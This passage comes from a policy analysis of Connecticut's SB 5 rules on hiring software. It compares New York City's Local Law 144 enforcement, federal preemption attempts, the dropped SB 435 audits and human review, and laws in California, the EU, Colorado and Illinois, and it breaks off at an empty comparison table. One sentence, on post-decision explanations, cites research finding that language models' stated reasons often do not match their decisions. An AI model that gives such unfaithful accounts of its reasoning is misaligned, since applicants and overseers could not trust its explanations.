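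*Null Compliance* checked 267 employers for these documents soon after enforcement began. It found that 14 (5 percent) had posted an audit and 12 (4 percent) had posted a notice, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

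These low numbers do not prove that most employers broke the law, because someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. Under the city's rules, Local Law 144 covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that treats a score as one of several equal factors has no duties under the law. The city left employers to decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* notes that they can stay outside the law by making sure human managers play the main role.

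Some employers may also have chosen to post nothing. Most of the audits in the early study were favorable, and the researchers suspected that companies had withheld unfavorable ones. A published audit showing bias could lead to a discrimination lawsuit, so a company's lawyers might reasonably prefer the risk of a city fine.

### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 through June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints and received very few. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring software, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local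 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data, and the public posting. They did not establish that all 17 were violations. The department knew of these companies because they had published audits, so they were probably among the more compliant employers in the city. Nobody checked a comparable group of companies that had not published audits.

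The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to improve how it handles complaints and reviews audits. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified. The refusal to study why so few people complain is the hardest to defend, because the department depends on complaints to find violations.

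Enforcement may now be improving. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) also warns employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. But neither reports a penalty under Local Law 144, so they don't yet show that enforcement has improved.

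### Which of these weaknesses Connecticut shares

Connecticut, like New York City, depends on complaints and on employers' own judgment. An employer decides for itself whether a score "meaningfully alters the outcome" and doesn't have to report that decision to the state. Connecticut will be harder to monitor in one respect, because its notices go only to applicants and employees. Researchers could visit 267 websites in New York because Local Law 144 requires public posting, but nobody will be able to repeat that study with Connecticut's notices.

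Connecticut's definition closes the largest gap in New York City's Local Law 144. Suppose an employer gives equal weight to a software score, an interview and a reference. Local Law 144 doesn't cover the score because it does not outweigh the other two. Connecticut's law covers it if it is enough to change who gets the job. An employer can still argue that its recruiters would have chosen the same people without the score, but it can't avoid the law just by keeping the score below half of the total.

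Connecticut employers also have less reason to avoid disclosure. They don't have to publish a bias audit, so they don't have to choose between a fine and giving evidence to opponents in a lawsuit. A notice may help someone start a discrimination complaint, but it doesn't show whether older applicants did badly. Employers also don't need data on race or sex to comply with the notice rules, whereas missing data was an obstacle in New York, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The Connecticut rule is therefore easier to follow, but the public learns much less from it.

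Connecticut's attorney general has a better record of looking for violations than New York City's department had in its first two years of enforcement. If he checks for hiring notices as he did for privacy notices, compliance should be higher than in New York. If he waits for complaints, it will probably be low, at least among employers without a lawyer tracking new state laws.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

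President Trump's administration has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI. Congress can override, or preempt, state law by passing a statute that does so or that gives an agency the power to do so, but by December 2026 it had passed no such statute on AI. The table lists the main steps, most of them described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

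| Date | Step | Legal effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 creates a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and restricts some federal broadband money | None directly |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None |
| June 4, 2026 | Two House members release a draft bill with a three-year ban on some state AI laws | None unless Congress enacts it |
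| July 1, 2026 | The FTC proposes a policy statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | None directly, though courts could consider its reasoning |
| November 19, 2026 | Representative Lori Trahan proposes that stricter state laws should survive | None unless Congress enacts it |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws. It is right about the executive order, which instructs federal officials and does not bind Connecticut employers. But the order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, so a state could lose funds over a law that no court has found invalid.

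Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act in court. On May 14, 2026, before any ruling, the governor signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change. The outcome should be slightly reassuring for Connecticut, whose law already consists mostly of notice requirements.

xAI has so far failed to block two other state laws. A federal district court refused to suspend a California law that makes AI companies disclose what they used to train their models. California has asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In September 2026, a federal judge in Minnesota refused to block a ban on software that creates fake nude images. xAI, which has appealed, lost mainly because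 it waited too long to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The California case is more relevant to SB 5 because both laws require companies to disclose information. SB 5 should be easier to defend, since section 11 exempts trade secrets.

Congress is the more serious threat to state laws. A draft House bill from June, by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The two are also behind the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits, and incident reports. It would preserve generally applicable laws and rules for deployers and users.

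Trahan's November proposal would protect the states further by preserving any state law stricter than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), which improves the chances of her version. But any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January must be reintroduced, and President Trump could veto it.

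### How much of SB 5 federal law could displace

The notices SB 5 requires from employers look fairly safe from federal override. Sections 9 and 10 regulate how employers use software, and the FRONTIER Act would not preempt state rules for deployers. The FTC's proposal also fits the notices poorly. The executive order asked the agency to address state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs, and an employer can disclose that it uses a ranking without changing anyone's rank. The Justice Department could argue instead that SB 5 burdens interstate commerce, but the state law covers only people and jobs in Connecticut and treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike.

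Section 8 is more exposed to federal override because it imposes a duty on developers. A supplier could claim that telling employers how a tool assesses people is a form of risk transparency, one of the areas the FRONTIER Act would bar states from regulating. The better argument is that section 8 falls outside that area because it requires a description of the product and does not mention risks. If a court disagreed, employers would still owe applicants the full notice but would lose their statutory right to the information they need to write it. They would then have to rely on their contracts with suppliers to get that information.

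Connecticut's discrimination law is the least vulnerable to federal override. It applies to every method of choosing workers, so it is the kind of general law that the FRONTIER Act would preserve. Title VII also leaves state discrimination laws in force unless they require or permit something it forbids. Even if a future statute removed section 13's sentence on covered tools, employers would gain little, because courts had rejected similar excuses long before SB 5.

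Claims about unintended discriminatory effects are a more likely target. The Justice Department already argues that federal guidelines on such effects push employers to choose people by race, and its task force could make the same constitutional argument against a state that holds employers liable for a disparity in software scores. That argument would threaten all of disparate impact law, including cases about written exams and height requirements, so a court could not accept it for AI alone.

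## Stronger requirements that lawmakers considered and dropped

Two stronger proposals reached the Connecticut Senate on April 2, 2026. The Senate replaced the first, the committee version of SB 5 (File 338), on April 21. It never voted on the second, SB 435 (File 365), a Labor and Public Employees Committee bill that would have required bias audits and human review.

| | Committee version of SB 5 | SB 435 | Enacted Act |
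|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed kinds of decision | Recruiting, but not scheduling or productivity monitoring | Scheduling, productivity monitoring and performance evaluations | Not recruiting, scheduling or productivity monitoring |
| When an output is a substantial factor | It is "capable of altering" the outcome | Same | It "meaningfully alters" the outcome |
| Reasons after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes | No |
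| Chance to examine and correct data | Only data the person did not supply | All data the tool processed | No |
| Human review | No | For every decision, and again on appeal | No |
| Bias testing | Tribunal must consider testing or the lack of it | Same, plus an annual independent audit | Tribunal may consider testing |
| Failure to give notice is discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private suits under the notice rules | No | Yes | No |

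### What the Senate took out of SB 5

The committee version published by the Connecticut General Assembly treated an output as a substantial factor if it helped in making a decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". In the earlier example, the manager already preferred Ana when the software ranked her first. That ranking would have counted under the committee's wording because it could have altered the decision, but it may not count under the enacted wording because it did not. The Senate's change narrowed the rule and also made it harder to apply, because an employer can usually tell in advance whether a ranking could alter a decision, but not whether it will.

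Senator Maroney had drafted a middle position in an amendment, LCO 4063. Its test was whether an output affected the outcome by "meaningfully altering how such decision is made". An employer knows how it makes decisions, so this test would also have been easier to apply before sending notices. The Senate instead adopted another amendment, LCO 4418, which did not include those words.

The committee version also listed examples of covered tools, including résumé filters that look for particular terms, tests of personality or reaction time, and software that analyzes faces or voices in online interviews. These tools can still meet the enacted definition, so deleting the list mainly left employers and applicants less certain about what is covered. The deletion matters more for another listed example, software that aims job advertisements at chosen groups, because the Senate also removed "recruit"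 from the covered decisions.

The largest loss for applicants was a requirement that employers explain adverse decisions. An employer would have had to give the main reasons, including how and how much the software's output contributed, what types of data the software processed, and where the data came from. The explanation would have had to be in plain language, in every language the employer ordinarily used with the public, and accessible to people with disabilities. The 58-year-old whom the accounting firm rejected would have learned how much SampleRank's score counted against him, though not necessarily the score itself.

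Maroney's amendment would have kept this duty only where the tool used data from a third party. The final text dropped it entirely.

Lawmakers also dropped the right to examine and correct data, which had always covered only personal data that the applicant had not given the employer. An applicant could have corrected a data broker's false report that she had been fired, but the right might not have helped if the software misread a two-year job on her résumé as two months, because she had supplied the résumé.

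Removing the opt-out provision probably took little protection away from applicants. The provision would only have required employers to tell people about an existing right in the state's privacy law, which the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research describes as a right to opt out of profiling for "solely automated decisions" with legal or similarly significant effects. That law exempts much of the data that employers hold about applicants, so many people would have been told about a right they could not use against the employer.

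### Notice as a matter of discrimination law

The committee version had two notice rules. Only the attorney general could have enforced the first, and the bill barred private suits under it. The second made it a discriminatory practice for an employer to use a covered tool without giving advance written notice, so a person who received no notice could have complained to the Commission and perhaps gone on to court.

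The second rule was stricter in other ways. It would have applied from October 1, 2026, rather than October 2027, and it was not subject to the trade secret exception or the attorney general's power to offer a cure period. But it would also have exposed an employer that had treated everyone equally and only forgotten a form to a discrimination case, so legislators had a fair reason to treat the two violations separately.

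Parts of the discrimination rule survive in the pre-decision notice. The committee version's ordinary notice had only four items: the use of a tool, its purpose and the nature of the decision, the opt-out information, and contact details. Maroney's amendment added the tool's trade name and the types and sources of data, which came from the discrimination rule. The final amendment, published by the Connecticut General Assembly, added how the data "will be assessed in reaching a decision", which neither earlier text required in the notice. Applicants therefore get a more detailed notice before the decision than the committee proposed, but they receive no notice afterward.

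The committee version and Maroney's amendment both provided that the Commission or a court "shall consider any evidence, or lack of evidence" of anti-bias testing. The final amendment changed this to "may consider evidence". A tribunal can therefore ignore the fact that the six-person restaurant never tested its job board's ranking, which it would have had to consider under the earlier wording.

Both earlier texts also banned using a tool in any way that "has the effect of" causing an employer to discriminate. The Act provides only that using a tool is no defense. Connecticut courts already recognize disparate impact claims, so applicants still have a remedy. But the dropped words would have helped anyone arguing that software can discriminate without intent.

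The Act is tougher than the committee version in one respect, because it no longer lets the attorney general offer a 60-day cure period for violations after 2027. The committee version set no end date for that option. However, it said he "shall" sue anyone who failed to cure a violation after receiving notice, whereas the Act says he "may".

### Audits and human review in SB 435

SB 435 covered almost any computation that helped in making a decision about a term or condition of employment. It had no minimum employer size. Its audit rule would have worked as follows:

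1. The employer hires an independent auditor whom the state labor commissioner has approved and who has no financial or operational interest in the employer or the supplier.
2. Before the employer uses the tool, and every year afterward, the auditor checks error rates, disparate impact, data sources, and the effect of any score cutoffs. The auditor also tests for less discriminatory alternatives.
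3. Within 30 days of finishing the audit, the employer files the report with the commissioner and posts a plain-language summary on its website.
4. If the audit finds "any disparate impact", the employer must stop using the tool unless it has carried out corrective action that the commissioner approved.

The fourth step went well beyond ordinary discrimination law, which lets an employer justify a disparity by the needs of the job. SB 435 had no such exception. It also gave the commissioner until January 1, 2027, three months after the ban was to begin, to define "disparate impact." A definition that ignored statistical significance would have banned some fair tools whose results differed between groups only by chance. A careful definition could have prevented this, but employers could not know in April what the commissioner would write.

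The timing clause was also badly drafted. It called for the first audit "not later than one year prior to" the planned deployment. Read literally, this would have made every employer wait at least a year between the audit and deployment. The National Law Review took it to mean an audit within the year before deployment, which is more sensible and probably what the drafters intended.

A person would have had to review every decision. The reviewer would have needed authority to change the result, training in the tool's limits and patterns of bias, and enough time to check the output and the data behind it. The reviewer could not have relied solely on the software, and the employer would have had to log reviews and interventions.

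This would have required the accounting firm to review the 360 applications that its recruiter never opens. At three minutes each, that is 18 hours of work for one vacancy. The firm might reasonably ask why it should buy a ranking tool at all. An applicant could reply that 18 hours is a modest amount of time to spend reading 360 people's applications.

Human review might still have changed fewer results than its supporters hoped. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people largely followed biased recommendations. Training might help, and so might having reviewers assess an application before they see the score, but SB 435 did not require them to assess it first.

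SB 435 would have let rejected applicants and employees examine all the data the tool had processed, correct mistakes and appeal to a human reviewer. Applicants and employees, or their representatives, could also have requested the latest bias audit. If a union represented them, the employer would have had to notify it in writing before testing, deploying or materially changing a tool. The bill would also have banned retaliation against people who used these rights.

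SB 435 would have let applicants, employees and unions acting for them sue for damages or ask a court to suspend the tool. The bill was also unclear about who could enforce it, because one section gave enforcement "solely" to the attorney general and the next created the private suits. The legislature's researchers read the two as separate remedies and took "solely" to cover only claims under the Unfair Trade Practices Act.

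### How far SB 435 got

The Labor and Public Employees Committee held a hearing on SB 435 on March 10 and approved a revised version 9 to 4 on March 19. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2026) lists 17 co-sponsors by early April. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on April 17, and it was still on the Senate calendar for May 4, two days before the session was due to end. LegiPlex's bill tracker, *Connecticut Senate Bill SB00435* (2026), lists no action after the Judiciary Committee's approval.

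Senator Julie Kushner, who chaired the labor committee and co-sponsored SB 435, was among the senators who offered the amendment that became SB 5. Her support suggests that at least some backers of the stronger bill preferred a narrow law to none. The amendment kept a little of SB 435. It expanded the inventory of state agencies' AI systems and set rules for agencies that acquire new ones, whereas SB 435 would have banned such purchases unless a statute specifically authorized them.

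### The case for stronger protection

Unions argued that workers need to know when software produced a result and have a way to challenge it. According to the Labor and Public Employees Committee's summary of his testimony, Arthur Bell of Teamsters Local 671 gave the example of a construction equipment operator with 30 years' experience and a perfect safety record. The operator could be passed over for a job because an algorithm scored his last three GPS signals poorly, and he would not know why or have a chance to give his side.

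The enacted Act might not help that operator. If the software only assigns work among existing employees, the employer can invoke the exclusions for scheduling and for minor changes in assignments. SB 435 covered both kinds of decision, so the operator could have seen the data and appealed.

The Connecticut AFL-CIO, a union federation, got several of the changes it wanted to SB 435, including joint liability for employers and suppliers. The committee also removed the exception for obvious interactions with software, which the federation's president, Ed Hawthorne, had called vague. Hawthorne also cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI. The survey question was about rules in general, so the result is weak evidence of public support for annual audits.

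Flores Romero and Nadolski (2026), law students in a Yale clinic that represents the AFL-CIO, argued for private suits in *Testimony of Diego Flores Romero and Karley Nadolski*. They warned that an attorney general with limited resources and other priorities could leave injured workers with "no guarantee of relief". They also wanted discrimination complaints to go through the Commission, whose procedures employers already know, to keep compliance costs down. Their argument about resources applies equally to the law that passed.

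The ACLU of Connecticut supported audits and human oversight because algorithms can perpetuate racial bias. The Commission also supported them. Its executive director, Tanya Hughes, described a system that detected that the top performers in science and engineering were men and then rejected women. She testified that courts often look for a decision-maker's intent, which is hard to find when the decision-maker is software.

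Banks and health insurers took the opposite view of existing law. According to the General Law Committee, both groups pointed to a memo in which Attorney General William Tong said that Connecticut's discrimination laws already apply to AI. The bankers questioned whether SB 5's employment rules were needed. Tong's point is compatible with Hughes's, because a disparate impact claim requires no proof of intent but does require data that a rejected applicant rarely has. The strongest reason to regret the loss of annual audits is that they would have produced some of that data and put a summary online.

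### The case against cost and complexity

The business association CBIA opposed SB 435 mainly because of its cost. CBIA's *Lack of Balance* (2026) put the price of one audit anywhere from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars and predicted that the bill would create the "most restrictive and costly" framework in the country. A local chamber of commerce estimated tens of thousands of dollars per system. CBIA gave no source for its range, which is too wide to show which businesses could afford an audit.

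For small employers, a lack of data would have been a bigger problem than the price of an audit. The restaurant with 20 applicants a year would have paid for an audit that could hardly distinguish bias from chance. A single audit by the job board for all its customers would have been cheaper and had more data. But combined results can hide bias in individual jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found with pymetrics. A better bill might have required audits from all suppliers, but only from employers with more than a certain number of applicants.

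The other main objection was that the bill was too broad. CBIA complained in *Workplace Technology Mandate Raises Employer Concerns* (2026) that the definition covered common tools such as skills assessments. The Connecticut Hospital Association told the labor committee that its members constantly adjust schedules and move staff between departments. SB 435 would have required a person to review each of those decisions if software helped make it. The association added that hospitals often could not give auditors access to the data inside suppliers' products. The bill left a serious gap here, because it would have required suppliers to provide what employers needed for notices and explanations but not for audits.

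The American Staffing Association, whose members handle very many applications, objected to the requirement in both bills to explain decisions after they were made. Software could write such explanations cheaply, but Roy and colleagues found that language models' stated reasons often do not match their decisions, so an employer would have had to check the explanations or base them on fixed criteria.

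Technology groups focused on SB 5. NetChoice called several of its standards unconstitutionally vague and wanted lawmakers to pass only the workforce training measures. The Chamber of Progress objected to broad definitions and compliance burdens, and CCIA asked the committee to pause the bill. NECTA, which represents cable and telecommunications companies, proposed covering only decisions that no person oversees. That would have exempted most hiring software, since an employer could have a recruiter approve whatever the software recommends.

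After SB 5 passed, CBIA took credit for trade secret protection and for enforcement by the attorney general instead of private suits. Both features were already in the bill by the March 4 hearing, where unions objected to them, so CBIA did not win them in the Senate's rewrite, though it may have influenced the first draft. The late changes that helped employers most raised the threshold, dropped the explanation requirement, and stopped treating missing notices as violations of discrimination law.

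### The governor and Senator Maroney

Three of Governor Lamont's commissioners raised concerns about SB 435, the clearest indication of his administration's view of the bill. Daniel O'Keefe, the economic development commissioner, opposed it as "overly restrictive" and said audits and human review would slow hiring. The higher education commissioner thought it premature. The labor commissioner, Dante Bartolomeo, agreed that people should monitor AI systems but said her department had no AI specialists and would need money to hire some before it could approve auditors.

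Before the signing, CBIA's *AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* (2026) reported that Lamont had confirmed he would approve the narrower bill, SB 5.

Maroney's committee presented the employment rules as a way to combine transparency with room for innovation. It compared the right to correct third-party data with the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the federal law that lets people dispute the information lenders use. The comparison is a good one and makes the right's removal harder to justify, because employers and lenders can both turn someone down over an error in a third party's records. The committee also described anti-bias testing as a "defense" against discrimination claims, although its text only required tribunals to consider the testing.

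### SB 4 and data from third parties

A separate 2026 consumer privacy bill, SB 4, might have restored part of what SB 5 lost. According to the Office of Legislative Research, sections 13 and 14 of the committee's version gave consumers who were denied employment because of profiling the right to learn whether the decision used personal data from a third party and to correct any inaccuracies. The bill also covered data brokers, facial recognition and pricing algorithms, according to CBIA's *AI Data Privacy Bills Advance Despite Growing Concerns* (2026).

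Both accounts date from the committee stage, so they do not show whether SB 4 became law or kept those rights. Lamont signed a privacy law, Public Act 26-64, on the same day as SB 5. Before relying on the correction right, a rejected applicant would need to check that the act contains it and that the privacy law's exemption for employment data does not block its use against an employer.

### What could return in 2027

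Unfinished bills do not carry over in Connecticut, so supporters of SB 435 would have to reintroduce it in the session that begins in January 2027. The AI working group that SB 5 created must report by February 1, early enough for legislators to act on its advice that year.

The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's list of the group's assignments does not include hiring audits or human review. The closest assignment is to study other states' AI laws and propose legislation. The group must also consider a special court for technology disputes, a permanent AI advisory council, and who should be liable when an AI agent acts for a small business. It may add any other recommendation it thinks appropriate, so it could take up the dropped employment rules, but it is not required to.

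If legislators return to the subject, the right to correct third-party data would be the easiest provision to restore. Maroney's amendment already contains a draft, the right would apply only when an employer used outside data, and the Labor Department would not have to approve auditors. Annual audits would need a budget, a workable definition of disparate impact and a way to handle employers with few applicants.

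## Comparison with California, the European Union, Colorado and Illinois

Much of SB 5 resembles other rules on hiring software, and parts of it match Colorado and Illinois statutes almost word for word. King and Ray describe its requirements for covered tools as a combination of concepts from California and the European Union. They are right about California, but the case for a European source is weaker, and their description leaves out Colorado and Illinois.

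### California's two sets of rules

California regulates hiring software through discrimination law and privacy law. The state's Civil Rights Council issued regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025. They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. An employer may not use such a tool in a way that discriminates, whether intentionally or in effect.

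California's regulations make bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case but do not require it. The factors for weighing that evidence are the same as Connecticut's. The California regulations also make a lack of testing relevant, so an employer that never tested is in a weaker position there than in Connecticut, whose Senate removed similar wording from SB 5.

California employers must keep applications, selection criteria and data from automated tools for four years. Sections 7 to 12 of SB 5 have no record-keeping rule. A Connecticut applicant might therefore file a complaint on time and find that the employer has already deleted the tool's scores, unless another law required the employer to keep them.

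California's civil rights regulations do not require employers to tell applicants about the software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have broadly required such notice, according to Ogletree Deakins. The state's main notice duty comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency's 2025 regulations on automated decisions, which require compliance from January 1, 2027. Holland & Knight (2026) lists the privacy act behind those regulations among the existing laws similar to SB 5. The act mainly covers for-profit businesses with more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue and smaller ones that handle or sell large amounts of personal data.

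California's privacy rules cover fewer tools than SB 5 because they apply only to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person who understands the output reviews it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. If a recruiter reads all 400 applications and weighs each software score in this way, SB 5 still covers a score that changes who gets the job, but California's privacy rules do not.

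A business that the rules do cover has four main duties:

1. **Pre-use notice.** By the time it collects the data, it must explain why it uses the tool, how the tool works and what rights people have.
2. **Opt-out.** It must let people refuse the automated decision, unless it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result. In hiring, it can also deny the opt-out if it uses the tool solely to assess how well people would do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.
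3. **Access.** On request, it must explain how the tool processed a person's data and how the business used the output.
4. **Risk assessment.** It must weigh the benefits of the processing against the risks to people's privacy.

The hiring exception makes the opt-out much less useful to job applicants. But it also gives employers a reason to test their tools, because an employer that can't show that its tool works and does not discriminate will have trouble relying on the exception.

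### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies most of its requirements to systems it classifies as "high-risk", including software intended to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, and software for decisions on promotion and dismissal. The Act also bans some products outright. Since February 2025, for example, it has generally prohibited employers from using AI that infers workers' emotions, whereas SB 5 would require only notice of such a tool.

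The Act divides duties between "providers" and "deployers", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains as developers and users. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its data for bias, test it and document how it works. Providers of hiring software normally assess their own compliance, so the Act does not require an independent audit like New York City's.

An employer that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must inform workers and their representatives before introducing the system at work, and tell applicants that it is using the system to make or assist a decision about them. It must assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the system. The provider must design the system so that they can override its output and are aware of the danger of relying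 on it too much. People largely followed biased recommendations in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, which shows why it is not enough for a recruiter to merely approve each result. This oversight duty does not entitle a rejected applicant to a new review.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives applicants a separate right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision significantly affects them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Connecticut dropped its own duty to explain adverse decisions and has no equivalent.

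Most of these duties have not started. In July 2026 the EU moved the start date for high-risk employment systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review and the amended *Article 113*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Only 8 of the 27 member states had designated their authorities by March 2026, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The European duties will begin two months after Connecticut's notice requirement. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by the start date, unless their design later changes significantly. Connecticut employers would have to base any argument for a similar exemption on the word "deploy".

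The duty to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, did begin on August 2, 2026. It applies to providers of chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026. The amended timetable postpones three sections of Chapter III but does not mention Article 86, which is in another chapter, so an applicant could argue that she already has the right. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so an employer probably has the better argument until then.

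In the meantime, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone, including rejections of job applicants. The July amendments also made bias testing easier by allowing deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Connecticut employers that lack such data have no comparable provision.

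### Colorado's 2024 Act and its replacement

In 2024, Colorado passed a much more demanding law, Senate Bill 24-205, which required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in employment, housing, lending and other areas. Deployers would also have needed a risk-management program and regular impact assessments. Businesses criticized both requirements, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

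Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Legislators had delayed it to June 30, 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The order did not decide whether the law was valid. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. The bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

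The new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay that date. The law drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the risk programs and impact assessments, but it gives people several rights after a decision that Connecticut does not. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a rejected applicant can expect the following if software materially influenced the result:

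1. **An explanation within 30 days.** The employer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, without waiting for a request.
2. **More detail on request.** This includes the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.
3. **Correction.** She can correct false or materially inaccurate data, but not opinions, predictions or scores.
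4. **Human review.** She can ask a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, look at the relevant primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output.

The correction right is stronger than the one in the committee version of SB 5 because it also covers data the applicant supplied. It overrides exceptions in the state's privacy law that would otherwise exclude many job applicants.

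Colorado also gives people a clearer way to hold a tool's developer liable. Its law says both developers and deployers may be liable under state discrimination law and divides fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. SB 5 does not address the developer's share of liability for discrimination.

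Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026) calls SB 5 less broad than Colorado's law. This is true overall, since Colorado's law also covers housing, lending, insurance and other areas, but Connecticut requires employers to disclose more before a decision. Connecticut employers must give each applicant all six items, while Colorado employers have to disclose only that they use the software and how to learn more, which they can do with a prominent link near the application form. Colorado's law also has no separate chatbot disclosure, and it excludes tools that people use solely to summarize information for human review. It would therefore probably exempt a chatbot that writes an unscored summary of an interview, which is a hard case in Connecticut.

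Colorado's attorney general must write rules on the explanation and review rights by January 1, 2027, and may also define "materially influence" with examples and presumptions. Sections 7 to 12 of SB 5 give no agency the power to settle what "meaningfully alters" means. But Colorado's attorney general must offer 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a cure is possible, except for knowing or repeated violations. That requirement lasts until 2030, while Connecticut's optional cure notices cover violations only through 2027. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming 0.4 of a full-time employee, which is very little for a law that covers so many industries.

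### Illinois's ban and unfinished notice rules

Illinois put its rules into its civil rights statute. *Public Act 103-0804*, passed as House Bill 3773, has applied since January 1, 2026. It makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, or to fail to give notice that it uses AI in employment decisions.

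The Illinois ban refers directly to effects, so an applicant does not have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. Failing to give notice is itself a violation, as it would have been under the committee version of SB 5. A person can therefore file a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights over a missing notice and may eventually be able to sue.

The Illinois statute covers recruitment, which Connecticut's does not, but it applies only to AI, meaning a system that "infers" how to produce outputs. A fixed rule that rejects everyone without a driver's license can be a covered tool in Connecticut but might not count as AI in Illinois.

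The statute also has a drafting problem: it requires notice to "an employee", and its definition of that word includes applicants for apprenticeships but does not mention ordinary job applicants. An employer could argue that it need not notify them. The argument is weak because the duty expressly covers AI used in recruitment and hiring, and most people affected by those decisions are applicants.

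In May 2026 the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) tried to resolve the doubt about applicants by including "prospective employees" in its proposed notice rules. Employers would have had to disclose the product and its developer, the decision and types of job involved, the tool's purpose, the categories of data, a contact person, and the right to request a disability accommodation. The notice would have appeared in every job posting and in employee handbooks, workplace displays and websites. Being told about accommodations would help an applicant who stutters, but Connecticut does not require employers to mention that right.

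The Illinois Department of Human Rights postponed its proposed rules on June 2 to consult other state agencies and gave no new timetable, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). The statute still requires Illinois employers to give notice, but the notice's contents, timing and format are unsettled. Connecticut's statute avoids much of this uncertainty by listing the contents itself.

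### The rules side by side

In the table, "civil rights" and "privacy" refer to California's two sets of regulations. The human review entries cover only reviews that a rejected applicant can demand, not those an employer may choose to offer.

| | Connecticut | California | European Union | Colorado | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
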